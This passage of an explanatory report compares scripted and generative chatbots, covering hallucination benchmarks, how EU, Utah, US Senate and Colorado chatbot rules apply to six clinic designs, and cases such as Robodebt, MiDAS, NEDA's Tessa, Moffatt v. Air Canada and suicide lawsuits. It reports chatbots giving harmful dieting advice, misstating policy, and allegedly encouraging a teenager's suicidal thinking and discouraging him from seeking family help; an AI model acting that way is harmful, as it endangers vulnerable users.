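which is close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues observed. The bank could therefore reduce the number of faulty replies just by keeping them short.

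Changing the search method also had an effect, but not a consistent one. Replacing keyword search with search by meaning raised GPT-5's rate on data protection from 20.1% to 36.2% but lowered GPT-4's from 30.9% to 20.1%. The study also reports a stricter count, of claims that the evidence contradicts, but this is hard to interpret because for some systems it is higher than the broader count that should include it.

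Commercial tools did poorly on a different task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance laws in US states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool mostly erred by reporting laws that didn't exist, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that did exist. Lexis+ AI's answers also sometimes changed depending on whether the researchers asked about a few chosen states or all of them.

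A specialised tool called STARA, which some of the researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. They found that many of its apparent errors were actually omissions in the official list, which government lawyers had spent months compiling. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so the gap between STARA and those tools is probably smaller than it looks. The omissions also matter for retrieval in general, because a system that faithfully follows an approved document will repeat the document's mistakes.

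Searching the open web instead of a chosen collection gives the program more information but also more chances to make errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) started conversations from 950 difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding. The strongest combination it tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. It found no support in the sources for 12.5% of the statements from GPT-5's agent and for more than half of those from the other agents.

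Other tests have found better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's research agent and 94% of the time for Claude with search. These studies used different questions and definitions of support, so they can't show whether retrieval is improving. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, and the rate of unsupported claims may well be lower now, but a bank would need to measure its own system on its own documents before relying on that.

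### A script with a generative fallback

A company can also keep its script for common questions and use a language model for the rest. The program sends a stored reply unless a trained classifier's uncertainty about the message is above a set threshold, in which case the message goes to the language model.

How much unpredictability remains depends heavily on what the language model does next. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), the model only picks one of the classifier's leading candidates or decides that none fits, so the customer still can't receive new text. In other designs, the model writes the reply itself.

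Rodrigues and Vas's classifier illustrates what happens when a language model is the fallback for messages that fit no intent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages fit none. The classifier correctly flags about 58 of them, and the language model answers those. It wrongly assigns the other 42 to an intent, so those customers get a stored reply to a question they didn't ask. Only about 6% of all replies are new text, but they answer questions for which the bank has no prepared reply and perhaps no help page to retrieve.

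Lowering the threshold sends more messages to the language model, so fewer customers get the wrong stored reply but more get sentences that no employee has read. The bank could avoid both problems by passing uncertain messages to its staff, but this would take staff time and wouldn't catch messages that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

### What each technique leaves

The table assumes ordinary sampling for language models. Making their output exactly repeatable would change only the last column.

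| Technique | Can it produce text nobody wrote? | Can it choose wrongly? | Does it vary between identical runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier choosing approved replies | No | Yes | Normally no |
| Language model choosing approved replies | No | Yes | Yes, in which reply it picks |
| Language model choosing lines to quote | No new sentences, but new selections | Yes, including by omission | Yes, in which lines it picks |
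| Template filled from a database | No, apart from the stored values | Yes, if the program picks the wrong template or record | No |
| Template with blanks a model fills | Yes, in the blanks | Yes | Yes, in the blanks |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Yes | Yes, in finding passages and in using them | Yes |
| Constrained decoding, fixed list of actions | No | Yes | Yes, within the list |
| Constrained decoding with a free-text field | Yes, in that field | Yes | Yes |
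| Script with a fallback that writes replies | Yes, in the fallback | Yes, including in when to use the fallback | Script normally no, fallback yes |

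## On which side of each legal line do hybrid systems fall?

A hybrid system that writes any part of its replies falls within most of these laws, while one that sends only approved replies falls outside most of them. The main exception is in the European Union, where a chatbot that uses AI to choose among approved replies probably has to identify itself as AI, although its replies don't have to be marked as AI-generated. Most cases depend on whether the law applies to each reply or to the whole product, whether choosing a reply counts as generating it, and whether one generative feature brings the rest of the product under the law.

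### One clinic, six chatbots

Suppose a clinic that treats anxiety and depression puts a chatbot on its public website and advertises it as a way to manage symptoms between appointments. A patient has missed two days of antidepressants, feels dizzy, and wants to know whether to take a double dose tonight. The clinic could build the chatbot in six ways:

- Menu: the patient chooses "Medication" and then "Missed dose", and gets a paragraph that a nurse wrote.
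- Selector: the patient types the question, a language model returns the number of one of 300 approved replies, and the program sends that reply.
- Template: a language model fills the blanks in "You have missed [number] doses of [medicine]. [Advice.] Call us if you feel worse."
- Document writer: the program fetches the clinic's leaflet on missed doses, and a language model writes a reply from it.
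- Drafted script: a language model drafted 300 replies last month, a nurse corrected and approved each one, and patients reach them through a menu.
- Script with fallback: keyword rules send stored replies to common questions, and a language model writes a reply when no rule matches.

In the table, a plain "yes" or "no" follows fairly directly from the wording of the law, the bill or the official guidelines. "Probably" marks an interpretation that a court could reject. The Colorado column does not account for two health care exemptions.

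| Chatbot | EU notice that it is AI | EU marking of its text | Utah mental health law | GUARD Act substitute | Colorado chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Selector | Probably | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Template with a generated sentence | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Document writer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
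| Drafted script | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Script with fallback | Yes | Only what the model writes | Probably | Probably | Yes |

### Does choosing a reply count as generating it?

The selector's language model makes it an AI system under the EU definition, so the clinic must give notice if the selector interacts directly with patients. The selector fits the description of a healthcare chatbot, which the European Commission lists as interacting directly with people. But it also fits "AI-enabled search and retrieval of information without generating or modifying content", which the Commission lists as not doing so.

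The chatbot description fits the selector better because it answers the patient's question in a chat window, as a person would. Like the bank's trained classifier, the selector responds to what a person has typed, and the Commission accepts any type of content or action as a response, so the text doesn't have to be new. A search box that lists five leaflets for "missed dose" would not fit the description, even if the same language model ranked the leaflets.

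The clinic's best counterargument is that it has nothing to disclose, because none of the selector's outputs are AI-generated. The Commission says that products combining AI-generated responses with human-curated content need disclosure "for the specific outputs in the interaction that are AI-generated". But Article 50(1) requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system, whoever wrote the words. The Commission says one purpose of this requirement is to prevent people from relying too heavily on such systems. A patient who gets the paragraph about the wrong medicine has reason to want to know that software chose it.

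The marking exemption for existing content covers the selector's replies, just as it covers the songs in a playlist, because all 300 replies existed before the patient asked anything. The model generates only a reply number, such as 212, which is exempt both because it's a short sequence of digits and because it passes between two programs without anyone seeing it.

So the selector is AI for the purposes of the notice, but the text it selects needs no mark, because the nurse wrote it. The notice is there to tell patients what they are dealing with, while the mark helps people distinguish machine-made text from human text.

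The selector probably falls outside Utah's mental health law, but only because of an exemption. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers a chatbot that "uses generative artificial intelligence" to hold conversations like those with a therapist. A general-purpose language model is arguably generative AI even when a program lets it return only a number. If so, the clinic needs the exemption for technology that "only" provides "scripted output", which seemed redundant for an app that only plays recordings.

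A regulator could object that the selector does more than provide scripted output, because it also analyses what the patient types. Utah exempts analysis separately, and only when it is used to connect someone with a human therapist. But the exemption for scripted output applies to "artificial intelligence technology". The most obvious use of AI in a scripted product is to choose which output to send, so the exemption would cover almost nothing if it excluded that use.

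The wording of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) also suggests that the selector falls outside the bill. The bill covers software only if its responses are "not fully predetermined" and its output is "adaptive or context-responsive". If choosing a stored reply to suit the patient's message were enough to make the response not predetermined, any software with context-responsive output would meet both conditions, and the first would be redundant. The first condition adds something only if it refers to the text of the reply. This is a further reason to doubt the Electronic Frontier Foundation's claim that such a definition covers all AI-powered tools.

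### Blanks, summaries and translations

Adding one generated sentence to a nurse's paragraph changes most of these answers. The European Commission says that Article 50(2) also covers content that mixes AI-generated and human material, so the template needs marking if the model writes the advice. In Utah, the chatbot no longer provides only scripted output, and under the GUARD Act, its responses aren't *fully* predetermined.

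If the model fills the blanks with only short values, such as "2" and "sertraline", its output doesn't need a mark. The Commission excludes short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters from the marking duty, and its examples include single words, image captions and interface labels. If the program also restricts each blank to a fixed list of values, the developers have allowed for every possible reply, so the responses are probably predetermined under the GUARD Act.

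A twelve-word sentence of advice from the clinic should not be excluded from the marking duty just because a caption can be that long. The Commission gives no word limit. It connects these exclusions to the purpose of the duty, and it describes what falls outside that purpose as content that people can't perceive or aren't meant to interpret, verify or act upon. Medical advice doesn't fit that description, because patients are supposed to act on it.

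By the same logic, though, a one-word answer to a medical question should need a mark, but single words are on the Commission's list. Suppose a model completes the template "Can you take ibuprofen with lithium? [Yes/No]" with "Yes". That answer is wrong because ibuprofen can raise lithium to dangerous levels, yet it probably needs no mark. The marking duty is about where content came from, so it is a poor guide to which content can hurt someone.

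The clinic can't exempt the document writer from Article 50(2) by arguing that the model only restates the leaflet the clinic supplied. The exemption covers systems that don't substantially alter the input data or its meaning, and the Commission lists AI-generated summaries among the changes that require marking, along with paraphrases that go beyond minor polishing.

The clinic could avoid the marking duty by having the model quote the leaflet word for word, as the London hospital's chatbot did with its guidelines. The output would then be a rearrangement of existing content, though the model could still omit an important line. If the clinic gave the document writer only to its own trained doctors, to support diagnosis, it wouldn't need to give notice either, because the Commission considers the presence of AI obvious to them.

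The laws differ more on translation. The Commission counts AI-generated translations as minor alterations that need no mark. Suppose the selector picks an approved English reply and a language model translates it into Polish for the patient. The text still needs no mark under EU law, even though no one at the clinic has read the Polish and a dropped "not" could tell the patient to take the double dose. In the United States, the selector would probably lose its advantage, because the response is hard to describe as scripted or fully predetermined. The approved reply fixed the meaning but not the Polish words. If the clinic had a Polish-speaking nurse check 300 translations in advance, the replies would be scripted again.

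### When does a person have to check the text?

Once the nurse has approved the 300 drafts, the drafted script works exactly like the menu, and none of the three legal tests depends on who wrote the first version. Patients never interact with the language model that wrote the drafts, so EU law requires no notice. Utah's definition requires a system that generates non-scripted output, and the finished product contains nothing that does. Every response also counts as predetermined under the GUARD Act.

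The drafts are generated text, and the company that provides the drafting tool has to mark them. But a clinic that uses another company's tool isn't the tool's provider, and the European Commission only encourages those who pass on content to preserve the marks. After a nurse has edited the text and pasted it into a database, any mark may well be gone. A patient could read replies that are mostly machine-written, without a notice or a detectable mark.

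Article 50(4) separately requires labels on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. If the clinic's replies counted as such text, the clinic could probably rely on the exception for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

The drafted script stays outside these laws even if the nurse reads it carelessly. A nurse who approves 300 replies in ten minutes spends two seconds on each, but the replies are as fixed as they would be after a careful review by psychiatrists. Having fixed text makes a proper check possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does one.

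Suppose instead that the model drafts each reply during the conversation and a nurse checks it before sending. The Commission requires no notice when the patient's main contact is a person who has "properly reviewed and sent" the output. It doesn't define a proper review, but it warns that the "mere possibility" of human intervention isn't enough, so notice is still required if the nurse only watches the conversation and could step in. In Utah, checking every reply probably counts as more than "limited" oversight, which would take the chatbot outside that law too.

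The U.S. Senate text has no equivalent provision. A reply that the model composes after hearing the patient's question isn't predetermined, no matter how carefully the nurse checks it. The clinic could argue that the nurse, not the software, gives the response. That argument is fairly strong if the nurse rewrites the drafts, but weak if the nurse approves nearly all of them unchanged.

A harder case is a model that rewrites the whole script every night without anyone checking it. The clinic has a decent argument under the GUARD Act, because each morning's replies are fixed before any patient sees them and the substitute doesn't specify who must predetermine a response. Its argument is much weaker in Utah, because the outputs come from a trained model with no human oversight. In the European Union, the nightly text would need marking, because the clinic's own system generates it and delivers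 it to patients.

### Does one generative feature bring in everything?

Suppose a script with fallback answers 95 out of 100 patients with keyword rules and the other five with a language model. How a law treats this system depends on whether the law applies to individual replies or to the whole product.

For the EU notice, the European Commission seems to consider both the system and the individual reply. A product that mixes scripted and AI-generated replies falls within Article 50(1), but only the AI-generated replies require disclosure. The clinic could apparently wait to give notice until the fallback writes its first reply. AKOS, the Slovenian agency, considers only the system in its guidance for companies, *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026). If the system meets the four conditions of Article 50(1), AKOS expects a notice at the first interaction,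 so all 100 patients would get one. AKOS doesn't discuss mixed products, so it may have simplified the rule rather than deliberately disagreed with the Commission.

A notice for everyone is the safer choice, but it has to be specific. The Commission rejects "Services on this website use AI" as too general, and it expects reminders in riskier settings, including health advice. The clinic could open the chat by saying that AI writes some of the replies, and then label each reply that the model writes. The label would matter most to a patient who has read three paragraphs by a nurse and has no other way to tell that the model wrote the fourth.

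The marking duty depends more clearly on the individual reply. In the final guidelines, the Commission excludes AI output that merely reproduces existing content. It also says that when a system can both generate text and make minor corrections, the duty doesn't apply to text it only corrects. The clinic therefore marks the five generated replies but not the other 95.

*Part 1* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, describes the draft guidelines differently, saying that Article 50(2) doesn't apply where an AI *system* merely reproduces existing content. Taken literally, that wouldn't help the clinic, because a system with a generative fallback does more than reproduce, so its stored replies might need marks too. The firm may not have intended this, since it treats source code as exempt but not a separate explanation in ordinary language from the same system.

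The Commission's version is also better because a marking method has to be reliable, meaning it must accurately distinguish AI-generated content from other content. If the clinic marked all 100 replies to be safe, detection software would identify 95 human-written paragraphs as machine-made. Giving too many patients a notice does little harm by comparison.

In Utah, one generative feature can bring the whole product under the law, because the clinic loses the exemption for scripted output when it adds the fallback. The fallback receives whatever the script didn't anticipate, even if the clinic meant it for questions about parking and opening hours and not for anything like therapy. For example, "I can't stop crying" matches no keyword rule about appointments, so the model answers it.

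The duties then extend to the scripted part. Utah Code restricts the sale and sharing of "user input", which it defines as anything the user provides to the chatbot, so the restriction covers messages that got a stored reply. The clinic must also disclose the AI before patients can use any of the chatbot's features.

The GUARD Act also applies to the whole product. It covers a "service or software application" that generates responses that aren't fully predetermined, and it doesn't require all or most of the responses to be of that kind. A court might overlook a fallback that generates one reply in ten thousand, but the text sets no threshold. The narrow-purpose exclusion is especially hard to use here because it requires software to be "unable to respond" outside its purpose, and a fallback exists to answer questions that nobody planned for.

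The case for applying that exclusion to the document writer is somewhat stronger. Its program can block calls to the language model unless the search finds a relevant leaflet, which is a stronger barrier than an instruction to stay on the subject. But a patient could write, "I missed a dose, and can you suggest a pasta recipe?" The search would find the leaflet, and the model would receive the whole message, including the request for a recipe.

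For a mental health clinic, the consequences could go well beyond a notice. Patients constantly describe their anxiety, and such emotional disclosures can help qualify a chatbot as an "AI companion" under the U.S. Senate text. If the clinic's chatbot counted as one, the clinic would have to verify every user's age and block anyone under 18, even from the stored replies. The selector could receive the same disclosures and remain open to teenagers, because it probably isn't a chatbot under the bill.

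The clinic might respond by offering the script and the language model as separate products. This would probably work if they were two apps with different purposes, but it would be much harder to defend if both ran in the same chat window, where patients would see one chatbot. None of the three American laws and bills contains a rule for deciding where one product ends and another begins.

### Colorado asks who runs the chatbot

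The clinic can probably use any of the six chatbots in Colorado without complying with the state's chatbot law. The version that the Colorado House amended in April 2026 excludes any chatbot used by an entity subject to the Health Care Availability Act, which governs malpractice claims. Another exclusion covers organisations bound by the federal health privacy law, but only "for a service rendered to a covered entity". That wording fits a vendor running a chatbot for the clinic better than a clinic answering its own patients.

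Both exclusions seem to have survived into the final law, because the August draft rules use the same numbers for the clauses before and after them. Utah's law has no comparable exemption. *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026) is an apt title for this example, because the exemption affects the clinic more than any difference between the six designs does. William Fry says companies should read the European Union's exemption for internal business applications narrowly.

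If an app company with no connection to a clinic sold the same software to the same patients, the software's design would matter. Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of the enacted law, describes a service that simulates human conversation through "adaptive" communications. The bill as introduced lacked that word. The selector is probably adaptive because it chooses a reply to suit each message, but a menu that sends everyone the same paragraph hardly is.

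The exclusion for narrow topics might protect the menu anyway. But the Colorado Department of Law's draft condition about dialogue on suicide or self-harm is especially hard for a mental health product to meet, because a responsibly designed menu would include an option for patients with suicidal thoughts.

The House text uses a weaker test, which excludes only software that can "maintain dialogue" on the subject, and a single reply with a crisis number doesn't maintain a dialogue. If that wording is in the final law, the department's draft is stricter than the statute it interprets. The House also applied the condition to every narrow-topic chatbot, so the document writer couldn't qualify just by keeping to one medical subject. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* changed "maintain" to "encourage" for voice- and text-activated assistants on consumer devices.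 Such an assistant could apparently discuss suicide at length and remain exempt, as long as it didn't encourage the conversation.

The law applies to whole services, but the fines may depend on individual replies. The House version set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each unlawful output separately. If the fallback wrote 30 sexually explicit messages to a teenager and the company had taken no measures to prevent them, the penalty could reach $150,000 even if thousands of stored replies had caused no problem.

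The app company might also try to avoid the definition by putting its document-writing chatbot inside a sleep-tracking app. The Senate committee added an exclusion for a feature within another program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". If the quoted words describe the sleep tracker, the exclusion could cover the chatbot inside it. If they describe the chatbot, the exclusion is circular, because it removes only what the definition already leaves out. The department's draft rules support the circular reading, since they apply another phrase in the same clause, about simulating emotional companionship, to the chatbot itself. On that reading, moving the chatbot into another app would not take it outside the definition.

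## Are scripted systems safer in practice?

Scripted systems are not reliably safer. A scripted chatbot can't produce a promise that nobody wrote, but a badly chosen rule can do more damage than a single bad reply, because the software applies it to everyone who meets its conditions. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula to demand money unlawfully from about 433,000 people. Michigan's MiDAS system used fixed rules to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The record on generative chatbots includes lawsuits over deaths, but much of it is allegations.

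Both government systems calculated sums that nobody had written down in advance, so they resemble the pocket calculator more than the bank's card menu. Neither was a chatbot, but they belong in the comparison because people chose the rules, and anyone who knew the rules and a person's records could work out what that person would be told to pay.

### A year's pay divided by 26

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to look for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how it worked:

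1. The department took a person's income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the year's fortnights.
3. It compared each result with the earnings the person had reported for that fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported.
5. If they didn't prove it, it demanded repayment of benefits.

Suppose a shop worker earns $26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and then receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight until the end of June. The worker truthfully reports no earnings in those 13 fortnights, but averaging the $26,000 over the whole year puts $1,000 in each. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The worker then appears to have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight and to owe 13 × $450, or $5,850, but actually owes nothing.

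Many people on benefits have casual or intermittent jobs, and the Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that this should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials.

Averaging wasn't new, either. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that compliance officers had previously asked people for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from employers. Officers could average the annual figure only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The department acknowledged in its own guideline that averaging could make a debt too large or too small.

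Under Robodebt, the department kept the formula but removed the person who checked whether it suited each case. Checking by hand had limited the department to about 20,000 investigations a year. Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old number. Recipients now had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held six years earlier. Some former recipients never got the first letter because the department had an old address.

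The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from roughly 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

There is no comparable figure for how often the amounts were wrong. A debt based only on averaging had no legal basis, but the amount could still be right or too low. When the department recalculated some debts from real pay records, it found that about 13,000 people had paid more than they owed, while others owed at least as much as they had paid. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found the results "frequently inaccurate".

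### Who knew about the averaging?

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that income averaging might not be lawful. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging. The scheme continued despite many tribunal decisions rejecting averaged debts, and stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law. The Royal Commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

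Robodebt had also passed an outside check. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that it was consistent with legal and policy requirements. In a paper, Meers and colleagues, who worked in the Ombudsman's office, described the scheme's debts as "accurate decisions" on the information the department had. They understood the formula and explained its weakness in the same paper.

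This was partly because an official misled them. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, as had a second official, who misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people, and it referred nobody to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. A rule that outsiders can read is useful, but it didn't protect anyone here while officials concealed the legal problem and the reviewers accepted the rule.

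The government promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund the money, and paid a further A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. Documents from the Royal Commission then led to the case being reopened. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which covered a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. The court didn't try that claim, because the parties settled. In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

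Financial loss was only part of the harm. The 2026 judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt demands, and the settlement allows claims by people who became mentally ill after such a death.

### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with income, and then treated the discrepancy as possible fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan based its description of the process on the allegations in the claimants' complaint, because it was deciding only whether to dismiss their lawsuit.

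MiDAS spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over the weeks. If the result conflicted with what the person had claimed, the software sent an online questionnaire with questions such as whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Anyone who picked certain answers, or didn't reply within ten days, received a finding of fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used.

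The penalty was four times the benefits, on top of repayment. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose the job, and receive $300 a week in benefits for the remaining seven. Averaged over the quarter, those earnings come to $500 a week, including the seven weeks without work. If the person missed the questionnaire, the agency could demand the $2,100 in benefits plus a penalty of $8,400, a total of $10,500.

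In a later ruling, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan confirmed that the agency's logic trees "mandated a finding of fraud" when a claimant didn't respond. A logic tree is a fixed series of if-then rules, like the bank's menu. The agency's trees treated people who never saw the question the same as people who ignored it, although fraud depends on intent.

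MiDAS may not have been entirely rule-based. One contractor, SAS, agreed to supply a separate fraud analysis for it, which could have affected which claims came under suspicion. But the system used a fixed rule to treat a claimant's failure to respond as fraud.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The first figures came from a batch of cases that computers had handled alone. Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final ones:

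| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first batch | 22,427 | Over 93% |
| Computer only, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports and lawsuits usually quote the 93% figure. Associated Press (2017) reported that this figure applied to the cases reviewed the year before, which explains why the final figure was lower. If that batch is part of the final total, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining computer-only cases. Across all 62,784 cases in the final review, it reversed roughly 44,000 findings, or 70%.

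These percentages cover mistaken findings of fraud, not mistaken findings of overpayment. According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat. Other cases involved the averaging error, in which the employer's quarterly figures included wages that the person hadn't earned in the weeks they claimed benefits.

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented some mistakes. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review, because the cases that reached an investigator may already have been stronger. An error rate of 44% is also still very high for accusations of fraud.

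*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the seized tax refunds, wage deductions, lost homes and bankruptcies that followed for the people accused. By February 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (Michigan Governor's Office, 2019). The average refund was only about $520, which can't have covered the loss of a home. About 3,000 people shared a further $20 million settlement, approved in January 2024.

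The federal lawsuit ended less well for the claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. The decision concerned the supervisors' personal liability, so it doesn't vindicate the software.

### The same mistake, thousands of times

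A careless official who averages someone's pay makes that mistake only in their own cases, and a colleague may do better. Robodebt and MiDAS applied the same calculation to every case, so everyone with irregular earnings was exposed to the same error, and the people most likely to have irregular earnings were those claiming benefits. Repeating the calculation would have given the same wrong answer, so consistency was no evidence of accuracy.

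Fixed rules did make the damage easier to trace. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts based on averaging and promise to cancel them all. Michigan could review every fraud finding from a known period, although in 2019 it was still looking for about 500 people it owed refunds. A company whose language model gave bad advice in scattered conversations would have to search for replies that might each be worded differently, and it could do so only if it had kept records of them.

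Several official remedies also rely on this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and considering a body to audit such systems. Michigan's legislators prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the state had acknowledged that no one double-checked the computer's conclusions.

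### Tessa: a script with something added

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of eating disorders. Tessa is a rare case of a scripted chatbot that became generative while serving the same audience. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the developers', the vendor's and the charity's accounts, which conflict on some important points.

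Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist, helped lead the team that built Tessa with funding from NEDA. The team had tested a version that could send only prewritten responses. She said they limited it this way because they thought AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders, and that by design Tessa "couldn't go off the rails".

The chatbot company Cass ran Tessa for NEDA. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said a systems upgrade in 2022 had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI to create new responses. He said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the charity was never told about it and wouldn't have approved it.

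In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its human helpline, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. The reply mentioned "healthy eating habits". When Maxwell asked for more detail, Tessa recommended a weekly weight-loss target, a daily calorie limit and a calorie deficit. Such advice is common for dieters, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

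Tessa's bad advice may not all have come from generative AI. In October 2022 another specialist, Monika Ostroff, had complained that Tessa was telling users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws said this text was "pre-scripted" and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the team had written it or that it was part of their original program.

Both could be right if somebody else added the text to the script later. In that case, the design had prevented Tessa from improvising but hadn't controlled who could edit its script. If Rauws was mistaken about where the text came from, all the known complaints could be about the generative feature. Michigan Public's report doesn't establish which explanation is correct. Rauws also mentioned a third incident, in early 2023, which did involve the generative feature, but gave no details for privacy reasons.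 Thompson didn't know which incident this was.

NEDA knew of Ostroff's complaint seven months before it took Tessa down, but it may not have known about the generative feature. The snack advice disappeared quickly after Ostroff reported it, as one would expect if it were a stored message. Deleting the answer Maxwell received wouldn't have stopped the model from writing similar advice in different words.

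Nobody has published how many users received dieting advice from either version, or whether any became ill as a result. Maxwell was testing the chatbot, not seeking treatment. The Tessa case is good evidence that an upgrade can undo a safety decision without the client's knowledge, but it can't show how often either design harms users.

### An airline chatbot of unknown design

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the tribunal member noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The decision therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot used generative AI, although people often cite the case as an example of generative AI inventing a policy.

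Jake Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. Its answer was that a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it wouldn't consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within the deadline, but the airline refused the request.

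The chatbot's reply to Moffatt could have come from a stored paragraph that nobody had updated. It was neatly worded and contained a link, and an airline employee later told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The conversation also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This evidence doesn't prove that the reply was scripted, since language models already existed and a company can also update a generative chatbot.

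The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked to find Air Canada liable. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, and that it made "no difference" whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. Customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

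The design could still matter in another case, because the legal standard was reasonable care, not perfect accuracy. A company with 27 stored replies has little excuse for not reading them, but a court would have to decide how much testing of a language model was reasonable. Air Canada offered no evidence about its testing, and the tribunal found that it hadn't taken reasonable care.

### Lawsuits over deaths

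The most serious claims against generative chatbots concern suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its characters and that the company had failed to protect him. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue, finding that they could succeed if the alleged facts were true but not deciding whether they were. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others, so the allegations were not tested at trial.

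Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. States have also sued, including Kentucky, whose attorney general filed a suit against Character.AI in January 2026 alleging that its product endangered children.

Less is settled in the chatbot cases than in Robodebt. The Australian government admitted that averaged debts had no proper legal basis, and a public inquiry took evidence from the officials involved. Chatbot conversations may show what the software wrote, but the parties can still dispute whether the software caused a death. The cause is hard to establish for any suicide, including those linked to Robodebt.

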